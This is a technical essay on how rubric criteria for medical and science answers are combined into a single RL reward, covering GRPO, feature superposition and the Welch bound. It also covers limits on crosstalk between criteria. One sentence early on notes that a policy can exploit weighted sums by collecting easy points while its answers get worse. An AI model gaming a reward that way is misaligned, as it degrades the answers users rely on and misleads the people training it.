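# Interference between rubric criteria that share one reward score

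## How several quality criteria become one reward score

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests. Medical advice and scientific explanations cannot be checked this way, and their quality depends on several things, since an accurate response can still be incomplete or far too long. For these tasks, developers often list the criteria for a good response, ask a second language model to check the response against the list, and combine the results into one number. The criteria may interfere with one another in this process. Some interference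 may be unavoidable, because a neural network represents a response as a vector with a limited number of dimensions, and a long list can contain more criteria than the vector has dimensions.

Such a list of criteria is called a rubric, a term from education for a marking scheme. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores a few dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of statements that are each true or false of the response. Their definition also requires the criteria to be independent of one another. A careful author can write independent criteria, but the scoring process may not keep them independent.

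### One prompt and its rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used atomic rubrics as a training signal for medicine and science. One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (excess acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. A language model used this reference answer to write seven weighted criteria, five of which are enough to show the mechanism.

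Suppose the policy writes four responses. Response A applies the formula correctly and then recommends the full 780 mEq. Response B recommends 150 mEq and gives no reasoning. Response C covers almost everything, and response D gets the dose right but omits the formula and the reason for a partial correction. The judge is a language model that receives the prompt, a response and a criterion, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.

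| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis that calls for caution | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
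| Points out of 19 | | 8 | 5 | 17 | 10 |
| Reward | | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The last row follows from what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. With $a_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, $c_k$ for the judge's verdict and $K$ for the number of criteria, the reward is the normalized weighted sum

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k c_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights with one value per label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common mistakes. They phrased pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding the mistake earns points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another common version, which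 gives undesirable behaviour a negative weight, divides by the sum of the positive weights only, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

Response A scores higher than response B, although A recommends about five times the reference dose. The judge made no mistake, and A would also score higher with the label-based weights. This happens because a weighted sum lets points on one criterion make up for points lost on another. A policy can learn to exploit this by collecting easy points while its answers get worse.

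Gunjal and colleagues also tested implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric with its importance labels and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. No formula specifies how the judge weighs the criteria, and there are no separate verdicts to inspect. This variant still gave their strongest results overall. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

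An intermediate option is for the judge to go through the entire list in one call but return a separate verdict for each criterion, which a program then adds up. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this joint evaluation, as opposed to isolation evaluation, which uses one call per criterion. Isolation is the current default, but a rubric of ten criteria needs ten calls for every response, and training requires a great many responses.

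### From rewards to a policy update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage. GRPO then updates the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

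GRPO is widely used. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a large reasoning model, and Gunjal and colleagues applied it to groups of 16 responses per prompt. For the four responses in the table, the advantages are about −0.45 for A, −1.13 for B, +1.59 for C and 0 for D. In this form of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage. The update therefore discourages A's correct calculation along with its dangerous recommendation. It does not push the policy towards or away from D, although D has the right dose.

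At this stage, the score no longer records the five individual verdicts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can receive the same summed reward. A response that met only the first two criteria in the table would score 10 points, the same as D, and GRPO would treat the two responses alike.

### How large rubric sets get

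HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is the usual example of large-scale rubrics. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and, according to *Rubrics as Rewards*, about 48,000 conversation-specific criteria written by clinicians. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes the criteria as detailed, objective, weighted statements that a language model can mark as pass or fail. In the 500-conversation sample used in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, each conversation has 2 to 32 criteria, with an average of 11.5.

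A judge that grades one conversation applies about a dozen criteria at a time, but a single network that had to hold a separate score for every criterion in the collection would need tens of thousands of scores. Anyone arguing that criteria outnumber dimensions has to specify whether they are counting the criteria for one conversation or for the whole collection.

### Reward models with one head per attribute

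A judge is not the only way to obtain several scores. A multi-attribute reward model is a single trained network that rates every response on the same fixed list of attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe a typical construction. They take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer that would normally predict the next word, and feed in the prompt followed by the response. The final layer then produces a hidden state $h$, a vector of $m$ numbers. Each attribute $k$ has a linear head, which is just another vector $w_k$ of the same length, and the attribute's score is the inner product

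$$s_k = w_k \cdot h.$$

Training adjusts the heads and the network beneath them so that the scores approach ratings in a dataset. The more familiar kind of reward model has only one head, which learns from pairs of responses to score the preferred one higher. Zhang and colleagues attach both kinds of head to the same hidden state and can average their outputs into one reward.

A judge in isolation mode receives one criterion per call, so its internal state for that call can be devoted to that criterion. It can also score newly written criteria. In the multi-attribute model, all the heads share a single $h$, computed once, so its $m$ numbers must hold all the information about the response that the heads use. The argument that a shortage of dimensions causes interference therefore applies most directly to the multi-attribute model, and it applies to a judge only with further assumptions.

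### Hidden states as sums of directions

To say what "fitting into" a hidden state means, researchers commonly treat it as a sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its standard form. A feature is some property of the input, for instance that a text mentions a dog or, in the present case, that a response recommends a safe dose. Each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and the network represents the feature by adding a multiple of that direction. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with the letter $v$ for directions in place of their $w$,

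$$h = \sum_{i} f_i v_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. Word vectors provided early evidence for this picture: subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" leads approximately to "queen".

If the directions have unit length, the obvious way to recover the value of feature 1 is to take the inner product of $h$ with $v_1$. This gives

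$$v_1 \cdot h = f_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} f_i \,(v_1 \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the value we want. The other terms come from the remaining features, each scaled by the overlap $v_1 \cdot v_i$ between its direction and $v_1$. These terms are zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other. But suppose a reward model's directions for "applies the formula" and "recommends the safe dose" overlap by 0.3. Response A fully applies the formula but doesn't recommend the safe dose, yet a reading along the second direction would still give it 0.3 for a safe dose.

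A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles. With more features than that, some must overlap, and the Welch bound sets a minimum for the largest overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then overlap by about 0.31, so a reading along one of them picks up nearly a third of its neighbour's value. This interference was tolerable because two features were seldom present together and a nonlinear step after the reading filtered out part of the error.

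Superposition means storing more recoverable features than there are dimensions. It certainly occurs in these small networks. In large language models it is still a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their result would carry over to real networks.

### Interference and trade-offs

Overlap between directions is one source of interference, which here means any change in one criterion's score or influence that comes from the other criteria and not from the response's quality on that criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* gives an example in which reordering the criteria flips one of the judge's verdicts on the same response. The response itself hasn't changed, so the different verdict must come from the scoring.

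A trade-off between criteria comes from the task itself, so it would remain even with a flawless judge. Gunjal and colleagues tried a generic rubric that applied the same four criteria to every prompt. One criterion asks for a full answer with sufficient detail, and another asks for a concise one. Past a certain point, each added detail makes the answer less concise. Before that point, a rambling answer that misses the question can become both shorter and more complete, so low scores on two competing criteria do not by themselves prove that they are in conflict.

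In principle, interference can be distinguished from a trade-off by holding the response fixed and changing only the other criteria. If a criterion's score changes, that is interference. If the scores stay the same, and the difficulty appears only when someone tries to write a response that does well on every criterion, it is a trade-off. The two need different remedies. Giving a network more dimensions may reduce the overlap caused by having too few, and a more careful procedure may correct a judge that is sensitive to the order of a list. Neither resolves a trade-off between detail and brevity, which requires someone to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other.

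Criteria can affect one another at four places in the pipeline. The first two, covered earlier, are the representation, where feature directions overlap, and the judge, whose verdict on one criterion can depend on which others are scored with it. The third is the sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equally weighted criteria have unequal influence when the judge's scores separate good from bad responses more widely on some criteria than on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain sum also ignores dependencies among criteria. In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, explaining why the first correction is partial is worth little if the response then recommends the full dose.

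The fourth place is policy training, where information can be lost even if the verdicts are correct and the weights are sensible. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GDPO* with a group of two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The first response gets neither reward. Whether the second gets one reward or both, GRPO computes the same advantages, because it adds the rewards before normalizing them. The policy therefore gets no stronger push towards a response that satisfies both objectives than towards one that satisfies only one.

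## How much directions must overlap when features outnumber dimensions

In the representation, the first of these four places, the minimum overlap between directions depends only on the number of features $K$ and the number of dimensions $m$. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra. Working out how much error the overlap causes takes longer, because the error also depends on how the network reads the features and how many are present at once.

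### The minimum overlap

Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, with $K > m$. Their inner products form the $K \times K$ Gram matrix $G$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i \cdot v_j$. The diagonal entries are all 1 because the vectors have unit length, and the other entries are the overlaps between different directions. The proof uses the eigenvalues of $G$, which are the factors by which $G$ stretches vectors along its principal axes.

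1. The eigenvalues add up to the trace of $G$, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is $K$.
2. The vectors span at most $m$ dimensions, so at most $m$ of the eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squares of all entries in $G$.
4. If $m$ numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. With every eigenvalue equal to $K/m$, the squares add up to $m(K/m)^2 = K^2/m$, so the squared entries of $G$ add up to at least that much.
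5. The diagonal accounts for $K$ of this amount, and the rest is the total squared overlap:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{K^2}{m} - K \;=\; \frac{K(K-m)}{m}.$$

The sum has $K(K-1)$ terms, since each pair appears once in each order. Its largest term is at least as large as the average term, which gives

$$\max_{i \neq j} |v_i \cdot v_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m(K-1)}}.$$

This is the Welch bound, from a 1974 paper by Lloyd Welch on the correlation between signals. Shi and colleagues derive it in the same way. It holds for any $K$ unit vectors, regardless of what they represent or how a network acquired them.

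When $K$ is much larger than $m$, the bound approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and adding more directions hardly raises it, but the number of overlapping pairs keeps growing. On average, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to at least $K/m - 1$. With twice as many directions as dimensions, that minimum is 1, which equals the direction's squared inner product with itself.

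### Five directions in a plane

For five directions in a plane, the minimum total is $5 \times 3 / 2 = 7.5$ and the Welch bound is $\sqrt{3/8}$, or about 0.61. In the regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of 0.31, and two more distant directions at 144 degrees, with an overlap of −0.81. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5 for each direction and to 7.5 for all five. The pentagon reaches the minimum total, but its largest overlap is 0.81 in absolute value, which is above the Welch bound.

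No other arrangement of five directions in a plane has a smaller maximum overlap. If we ignore signs, the directions are five lines through one point, which divide 180 degrees into five angles. At least one angle is therefore 36 degrees or less, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81. A set of directions reaches the Welch bound only if its total squared overlap is minimal and all its overlaps have the same size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this is possible only if $K$ is at most $m(m+1)/2$. In a plane the limit is three, so three directions at 120 degrees to each other can reach the bound, but five cannot.

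Minimizing the total squared overlap does not guarantee a useful arrangement. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) describes an extreme case. In a plane, this case has two perpendicular axes with two features assigned to each. The total squared overlap is 4, the minimum for four directions in a plane, but no readout can distinguish between the two features on the same axis.

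### When overlap becomes error

A network does not have to read a feature along that feature's own direction. Let $u_i$ be the vector that reads feature $i$, and let $\xi$ be whatever part of the hidden state the features do not account for. The reading then splits into three parts:

$$u_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(u_i \cdot v_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (u_i \cdot v_j)\, f_j}_{\text{crosstalk}} + \underbrace{u_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{residual}}.$$

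The crosstalk depends on the inner products between a readout vector and the other features' directions. The overlaps among the feature directions themselves do not appear in the formula. In the earlier example, the directions for "applies the formula" ($v_1$) and "recommends the safe dose" ($v_2$) overlap by 0.3, so reading along $v_2$ gave response A an undeserved 0.3 for a safe dose. The vector $u_2 = (v_2 - 0.3\,v_1)/0.91$ has an inner product of 0 with $v_1$ and 1 with $v_2$, so reading along it gives response A exactly 0. The only drawback is that $u_2$ is about 5 percent longer than $v_2$ and can amplify the residual.

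The same correction works for any number of features, provided that no direction is a linear combination of the others. That requires $K$ to be at most $m$. Up to that point, crosstalk comes from a flaw in the readout that better training could remove, not from a shortage of dimensions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that a large measured overlap between two feature directions does not prove that the features interfere. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors and add the same long vector to each, so the resulting feature directions almost coincide. They add a second long vector, nearly orthogonal to everything else, to each readout vector, and each feature remains readable. This construction requires long vectors. If feature and readout vectors all have a length close to 1 and the readout is accurate, different features must have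 nearly orthogonal directions.

Borobia and colleagues prove that once $K$ exceeds $m$, readout vectors that return every feature at full strength, meaning $u_i \cdot v_i = 1$, cannot remove all the crosstalk. The matrix $M$ of inner products $u_i \cdot v_j$ has trace $K$ and rank at most $m$, so an argument like the one for the Gram matrix shows that the squared crosstalk weights add up to at least $K(K-m)/m$. The full-strength condition is necessary because halving every readout vector would halve the crosstalk along with the signal.

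Some features can have more crosstalk than others. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and define the leverage of feature $i$ as $\ell_i = v_i^\top (VV^\top)^{-1} v_i$. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $m$. Borobia and colleagues show that the best full-strength linear readout of feature $i$ has squared crosstalk weights that add up to $1/\ell_i - 1$. A feature with leverage 1 has a dimension to itself and no crosstalk. In the pentagon, every feature has a leverage of 2/5 and a crosstalk of 1.5. Suppose instead that one of the five features has one axis of the plane to itself and the other four share the second axis. The first feature then has no crosstalk, but the other four each have a leverage of 1/4 and a crosstalk of 3. This change removes 1.5 of crosstalk from the first feature and adds 6 across the other four, raising the total from 7.5 to 12.

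### The limit for linear readouts

A readout can also accept a weaker signal in return for less crosstalk. To find the best compromise, suppose that the features are uncorrelated, that each has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that there is no residual. The expected squared error, added up over all features, is then $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M - I$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which corresponds to a perfect readout. But $I$ has rank $K$ and $M$ has rank at most $m$. The best $M$ reproduces $m$ dimensions of the identity and misses the other $K - m$, so

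$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (u_i \cdot h - f_i)^2 \;\ge\; (K - m)\,\sigma^2.$$

This limit, which Shi and colleagues present in their survey, applies to every linear readout and every arrangement of directions. In the pentagon, reading each feature along its own direction produces a total error of $7.5\,\sigma^2$, or $1.5\,\sigma^2$ per feature. That is worse than always guessing the mean, which gives an error of $\sigma^2$ per feature. Multiplying every reading by 0.4 reduces the total to $3\,\sigma^2$, the minimum, but still leaves 60 percent of each feature's variance unexplained.

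This limit assumes that the features are uncorrelated. The general error formula in the same survey implies that, for correlated features, the limit is the sum of the $K - m$ smallest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. This sum can be zero. For example, if five features vary only in two fixed patterns, two dimensions can hold all five without error. Counting features is therefore not enough to show that a linear readout must fail.

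### Two features in one dimension

Nonlinear readouts can beat this limit when features are sparse, or usually absent. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them in opposite directions on a single line, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The nonlinear readout uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

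| Features present | $h$ | ReLU reading of $f_1$ | ReLU reading of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The readout fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. A standard measure of its quality is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the mean. For each feature,

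$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is about 0.95 when $p$ is 5 percent and 0.99 when $p$ is 1 percent. The best linear readout has an $R^2$ of 1/2 at every $p$, because half of the variance in $h$ comes from the other feature. This agrees with the limit above. With two features in one dimension, linear readouts must lose one feature's worth of variance in total, and here each feature loses half.

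The advantage of ReLU disappears as the features become more common. At $p = 1/3$ both readouts have an $R^2$ of 1/2, and at higher $p$ the ReLU readout is worse. No readout could correct the error in the last row of the table, because the hidden state is the same whether both features are present or neither is. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a collision with colours. If red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a dark red and a medium salmon receive the same vector.

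### Which arrangements networks learn

Small networks also learn opposite pairs. In the five-feature experiment by Elhage and colleagues, these pairs appeared at a stage between the two orthogonal features and the pentagon. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. Larger toy networks also arranged features in triangles and tetrahedra, often in separate blocks at right angles to each other, so that features interfered only within their own block.

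A shortage of dimensions sets the minimum crosstalk, but a network can have much more, depending partly on its training objective. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with different loss functions. Those that minimized the squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum crosstalk, measured under the best linear readout. Those that minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, came within 0.02 percent of the minimum.

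Overlap can be useful when features are correlated. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". They usually occur together, so if their directions are similar, each adds to the other's reading and both are easier to detect. The overlap is a problem in a text about Christmas in July, because "Christmas" still adds to the reading for "December".

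### Overlaps measured in language models

Before looking for the same effects in full-sized language models, Liu and colleagues trained toy networks on up to 10,240 features that occurred with different frequencies. They controlled how many features a network stored with a setting that shrinks or enlarges its weights during training. When the network stored only the most frequent features, most of its error came from the features it dropped. When it stored all of them, the error came mainly from overlap and fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$ across a wide range of frequency distributions.

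They then examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model's final matrix has one row for each token, so more than 50,000 tokens share a hidden state of at most a few thousand dimensions. They treated each token as a feature, scaled the rows to unit length and computed the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap was roughly $1/m$, close to the theoretical minimum when $K$ is much larger than $m$. The part of the models' loss that depends on width fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the toy networks' exponent of −1.

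These results fit the idea that language models pack many features into few dimensions. They do not show that training finds an especially good arrangement, since random directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. Tokens in the output matrix may also behave differently from the internal features a judge or reward model uses to assess a response.

Borobia and colleagues compared 40 matrices from released models with random directions of the same number and dimension. Of the matrices, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and 16 were weight matrices of a language model. For each matrix, they computed the smallest mean squared crosstalk that a full-strength linear readout could achieve. All 40 had more crosstalk than the random directions. They exceeded the minimum possible for their number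 of directions and dimension by 0.6 to 20 percent, while random directions came within 0.05 percent of it.

For one small language model, the researchers also compared autoencoders for the trained model with autoencoders for a randomly initialized copy. The excess in the random copy was below 0.7 percent in all ten layers, so the larger excess in the trained model probably comes from what it learned. Still, most of the crosstalk in these matrices follows from $K$ and $m$ alone. But $K$ here is the length of the autoencoder's list, which its developers choose, so the figures do not measure how many features a model has.

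### Room for exponentially many directions

Random directions come so close to the minimum because their coordinates cancel. Suppose that a coin flip sets each of the $m$ coordinates of a vector to either $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of $m$ random signs, which is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size. Large overlaps are very unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent random numbers, gives

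$$P\big(|v_i \cdot v_j| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-m\mu^2/2}.$$

There are fewer than $K^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is less than $K^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. If this bound is below 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap within $\mu$. Solving for $K$ gives about $e^{m\mu^2/4}$ directions. In 4,096 dimensions, about 28,000 directions fit if overlaps may reach 0.1, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ fit if they may reach 0.2. Doubling the number of dimensions squares these figures.

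The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space can grow exponentially with its dimension, where "nearly orthogonal" means that any two of them overlap only slightly. When many features are present together, their small overlaps with another feature can add up to a large error in reading that feature.

### How many features can be present at once

Let $s$ be the number of features present at the same time. The number of dimensions a network needs depends on the readout and how reliable it has to be. The table leaves out constant factors.

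| Readout | Guarantee | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map (Garg and colleagues) | Every feature within an error $\varepsilon$, for every input with at most $s$ features present and values between −1 and 1 | At least $\frac{s^2}{\log s}\log\frac{K}{s}$; $s^2 \log K$ is enough |
| Sparse optimization (classical result in Garg and colleagues) | Exact values for every input with at most $s$ features present, without residual | $s \log\frac{K}{s}$ is enough |
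| Linear readout along random directions (Vompa) | Every feature within $\varepsilon$, with high probability, for $s$ present features fixed in advance | $s \log K$ is enough |
| ReLU with an added constant (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Which features are present, with high probability, for features that are 0 or 1 and present at random, $s$ on average | $s \log K$ is enough |

The quadratic growth for a fixed linear map comes from the worst case, in which the errors from all $s$ features add up. If every overlap is below $\varepsilon/s$, the total error cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. Random directions have overlaps this small when the number of dimensions is proportional to $s^2 \log K / \varepsilon^2$.

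Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions and readout vectors does much better. If $m$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A theorem from graph theory then implies that some readout vector has noticeable inner products with at least $2s$ other features. At least $s$ of those inner products have the same sign, and an input that contains exactly those $s$ features causes an error of more than $\varepsilon$ in the reading. The result requires a fixed $\varepsilon$ and a $K$ that is large compared with $s$. For features that are either 0 or 1, it still holds if the readout adds a constant and applies ReLU. The success of ReLU in one dimension is consistent with this, because that readout also fails in its worst case, when both features are present.

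Sparse optimization comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. For each hidden state, it finds the combination of features that produces that state and has the smallest sum of absolute values. Doubling $s$ then roughly doubles the required dimensions, whereas a fixed linear map would need about four times as many. The method requires known directions that satisfy a stronger condition than small pairwise overlaps, and it runs a search for every input. The linear heads of a multi-attribute reward model compute only one inner product per attribute.

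Vompa keeps the linear readout and relaxes the guarantee. For a set of features fixed before the random directions are drawn, the crosstalk terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt{s}$ and not like $s$. Without noise, the readings of all features are within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{2s}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

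This is compatible with the quadratic lower bound. Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for every possible group of $s$ features, including the worst cases, where all the crosstalk has the same sign. Vompa allows a small probability that such a group occurs.

For 100,000 features with 10 present at once, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 1,350 dimensions, and the random construction of Garg and colleagues gives about 22,100. With only 1,000 features, the same formulas give about 980 and 14,700. At that size, 1,000 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own, so the worst-case guarantee of Garg and colleagues is useless and Vompa's formula saves almost no dimensions. Both formulas are sufficient conditions, so a real network might need fewer dimensions. But the exponential capacity of high-dimensional spaces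 helps mainly when there are very many features and few of them are present together.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a small example of the gap between worst and typical cases. Their arrangement has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7, which meets the Welch bound exactly. Each feature is present or absent. If $s$ features are present, the reading of an absent feature is at most $s/7$, and that of a present feature is at least $1 - (s-1)/7$. A threshold between the two is certain to work only if $s/7$ is smaller, which holds for up to three features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that three is the exact limit for a guarantee that covers every combination, but in their illustration the same arrangement correctly identifies a set of six. More generally, such guarantees end at around $\sqrt{m}$ features, while almost all random combinations remain readable up to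 around $m/\log K$.

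## What overlapping directions do to a single reward score

The limits so far apply to reading every feature separately. A policy update needs only one number per response, so the hidden state doesn't have to keep the criteria separate as long as it preserves their intended weighted sum. This requires far fewer dimensions, unless the same state has to support several different weightings.

### One weighted sum fits in one dimension

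Treat the $K$ criteria as features, and let $f_k$ be the degree to which a response meets criterion $k$. The columns of the matrix $V$ are the criteria's directions, which may now have any length, so $h = Vf$. A linear reward head $u$ then gives

$$r = u \cdot h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u \cdot v_k)\, f_k = (V^\top u) \cdot f.$$

The reward is always a weighted sum of the criteria, but the weight on criterion $k$ is $u \cdot v_k$, regardless of the weight $a_k$ the developers intended. The vector $V^\top u$ holds these effective weights. Since $u$ has only $m$ entries, the possible effective weights for a given $V$ form a space of at most $m$ dimensions. If $K$ exceeds $m$, most weightings lie outside that space.

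But training can also change $V$. Suppose every criterion uses the same unit vector $e$, scaled by its weight, so that $v_k = a_k e$. The hidden state is then $(a \cdot f)\,e$, and reading it along $e$ gives exactly the intended sum. The bicarbonate rubric needs only one coordinate, which holds $5f_1 + 5f_2 + 4f_3 + 3f_4 + 2f_5$. One coordinate would also be enough for all 48,000 criteria in HealthBench if their weights never changed.

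The reward has no error in this arrangement, even though the directions are parallel and so overlap completely. The Welch bound limits how well a network can keep criteria apart, but computing a fixed sum doesn't require keeping them apart. Because the directions are parallel, though, nobody can recover the separate verdicts from the hidden state, just as nobody can recover them from the summed reward.

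More generally, a given $V$ can exactly represent a weighting $a$ if and only if any two responses with the same hidden state should get the same reward under $a$.

### Many weightings of the same state

A state can run short of dimensions when it must support several weightings. A multi-attribute reward model needs one weighting per head, with a 1 for that head's attribute and a 0 for the others. A personalized reward model needs one per user. Rubrics with prompt-specific weights add more weightings if a head applies those weights after the network has computed the state.

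Let the matrix $A$ have one row for each of $N$ desired weightings, and let $U$ have one column for each of the $N$ heads. The effective weights are then the rows of $B = U^\top V$, which has rank at most $m$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the criteria, and let each head include a constant, so that averages do not matter. The expected squared error, added up over all the weightings, is

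$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (A - B)(f - \mathbb{E}f) \rVert^2 = \lVert (A - B)\,\Sigma^{1/2} \rVert_F^2,$$

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. A theorem by Eckart and Young from 1936 gives the best approximation of a matrix by one of rank $m$: keep its $m$ largest singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its principal axes, and set the rest to zero. The least possible error is therefore

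$$\min_{U,V} \; \lVert (A - U^\top V)\,\Sigma^{1/2} \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i > m} \sigma_i\big(A\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^2.$$

The squared singular values are also the eigenvalues of $A \Sigma A^\top$, the covariance matrix of the intended scores. An exact result therefore needs as many dimensions as there are independent ways in which the intended scores vary, which can be much smaller than the number of criteria.

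| What one hidden state must serve | Dimensions needed for zero error |
|---|---|
| One fixed weighted sum of any number of criteria | 1 |
| A separate head for each of $K$ uncorrelated criteria | $K$ |
| $N$ weightings of $K$ uncorrelated criteria | The rank of $A$, at most the smaller of $N$ and $K$ |
| Any weightings of criteria that vary in only $q$ independent patterns | At most $q$ |

When $A$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the earlier limit for linear readouts, which is the sum of the $K - m$ smallest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The heads in the multi-attribute model of Zhang and colleagues have the linear form assumed here.

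Prompt-specific weights do not always create a shortage of dimensions. A reward model processes the prompt before the response, so its earlier layers could in principle determine the weights, combine the criteria and pass on only the sum. One dimension of the final state would then be enough again, although the earlier layers would still have to evaluate each criterion. The limit applies when the criteria are weighted after the final state has been computed.

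### Correlated criteria cost less

Suppose that each criterion has variance 1, that every pair has the same correlation $\rho \geq 0$, and that each criterion has its own head. The covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of $1 + (K-1)\rho$, and the others are all $1 - \rho$, so $m$ dimensions leave an error of

$$(K - m)(1 - \rho).$$

For 100 criteria in 10 dimensions, this is 90 percent of the total variance if the criteria are uncorrelated and 9 percent if their correlation is 0.9.

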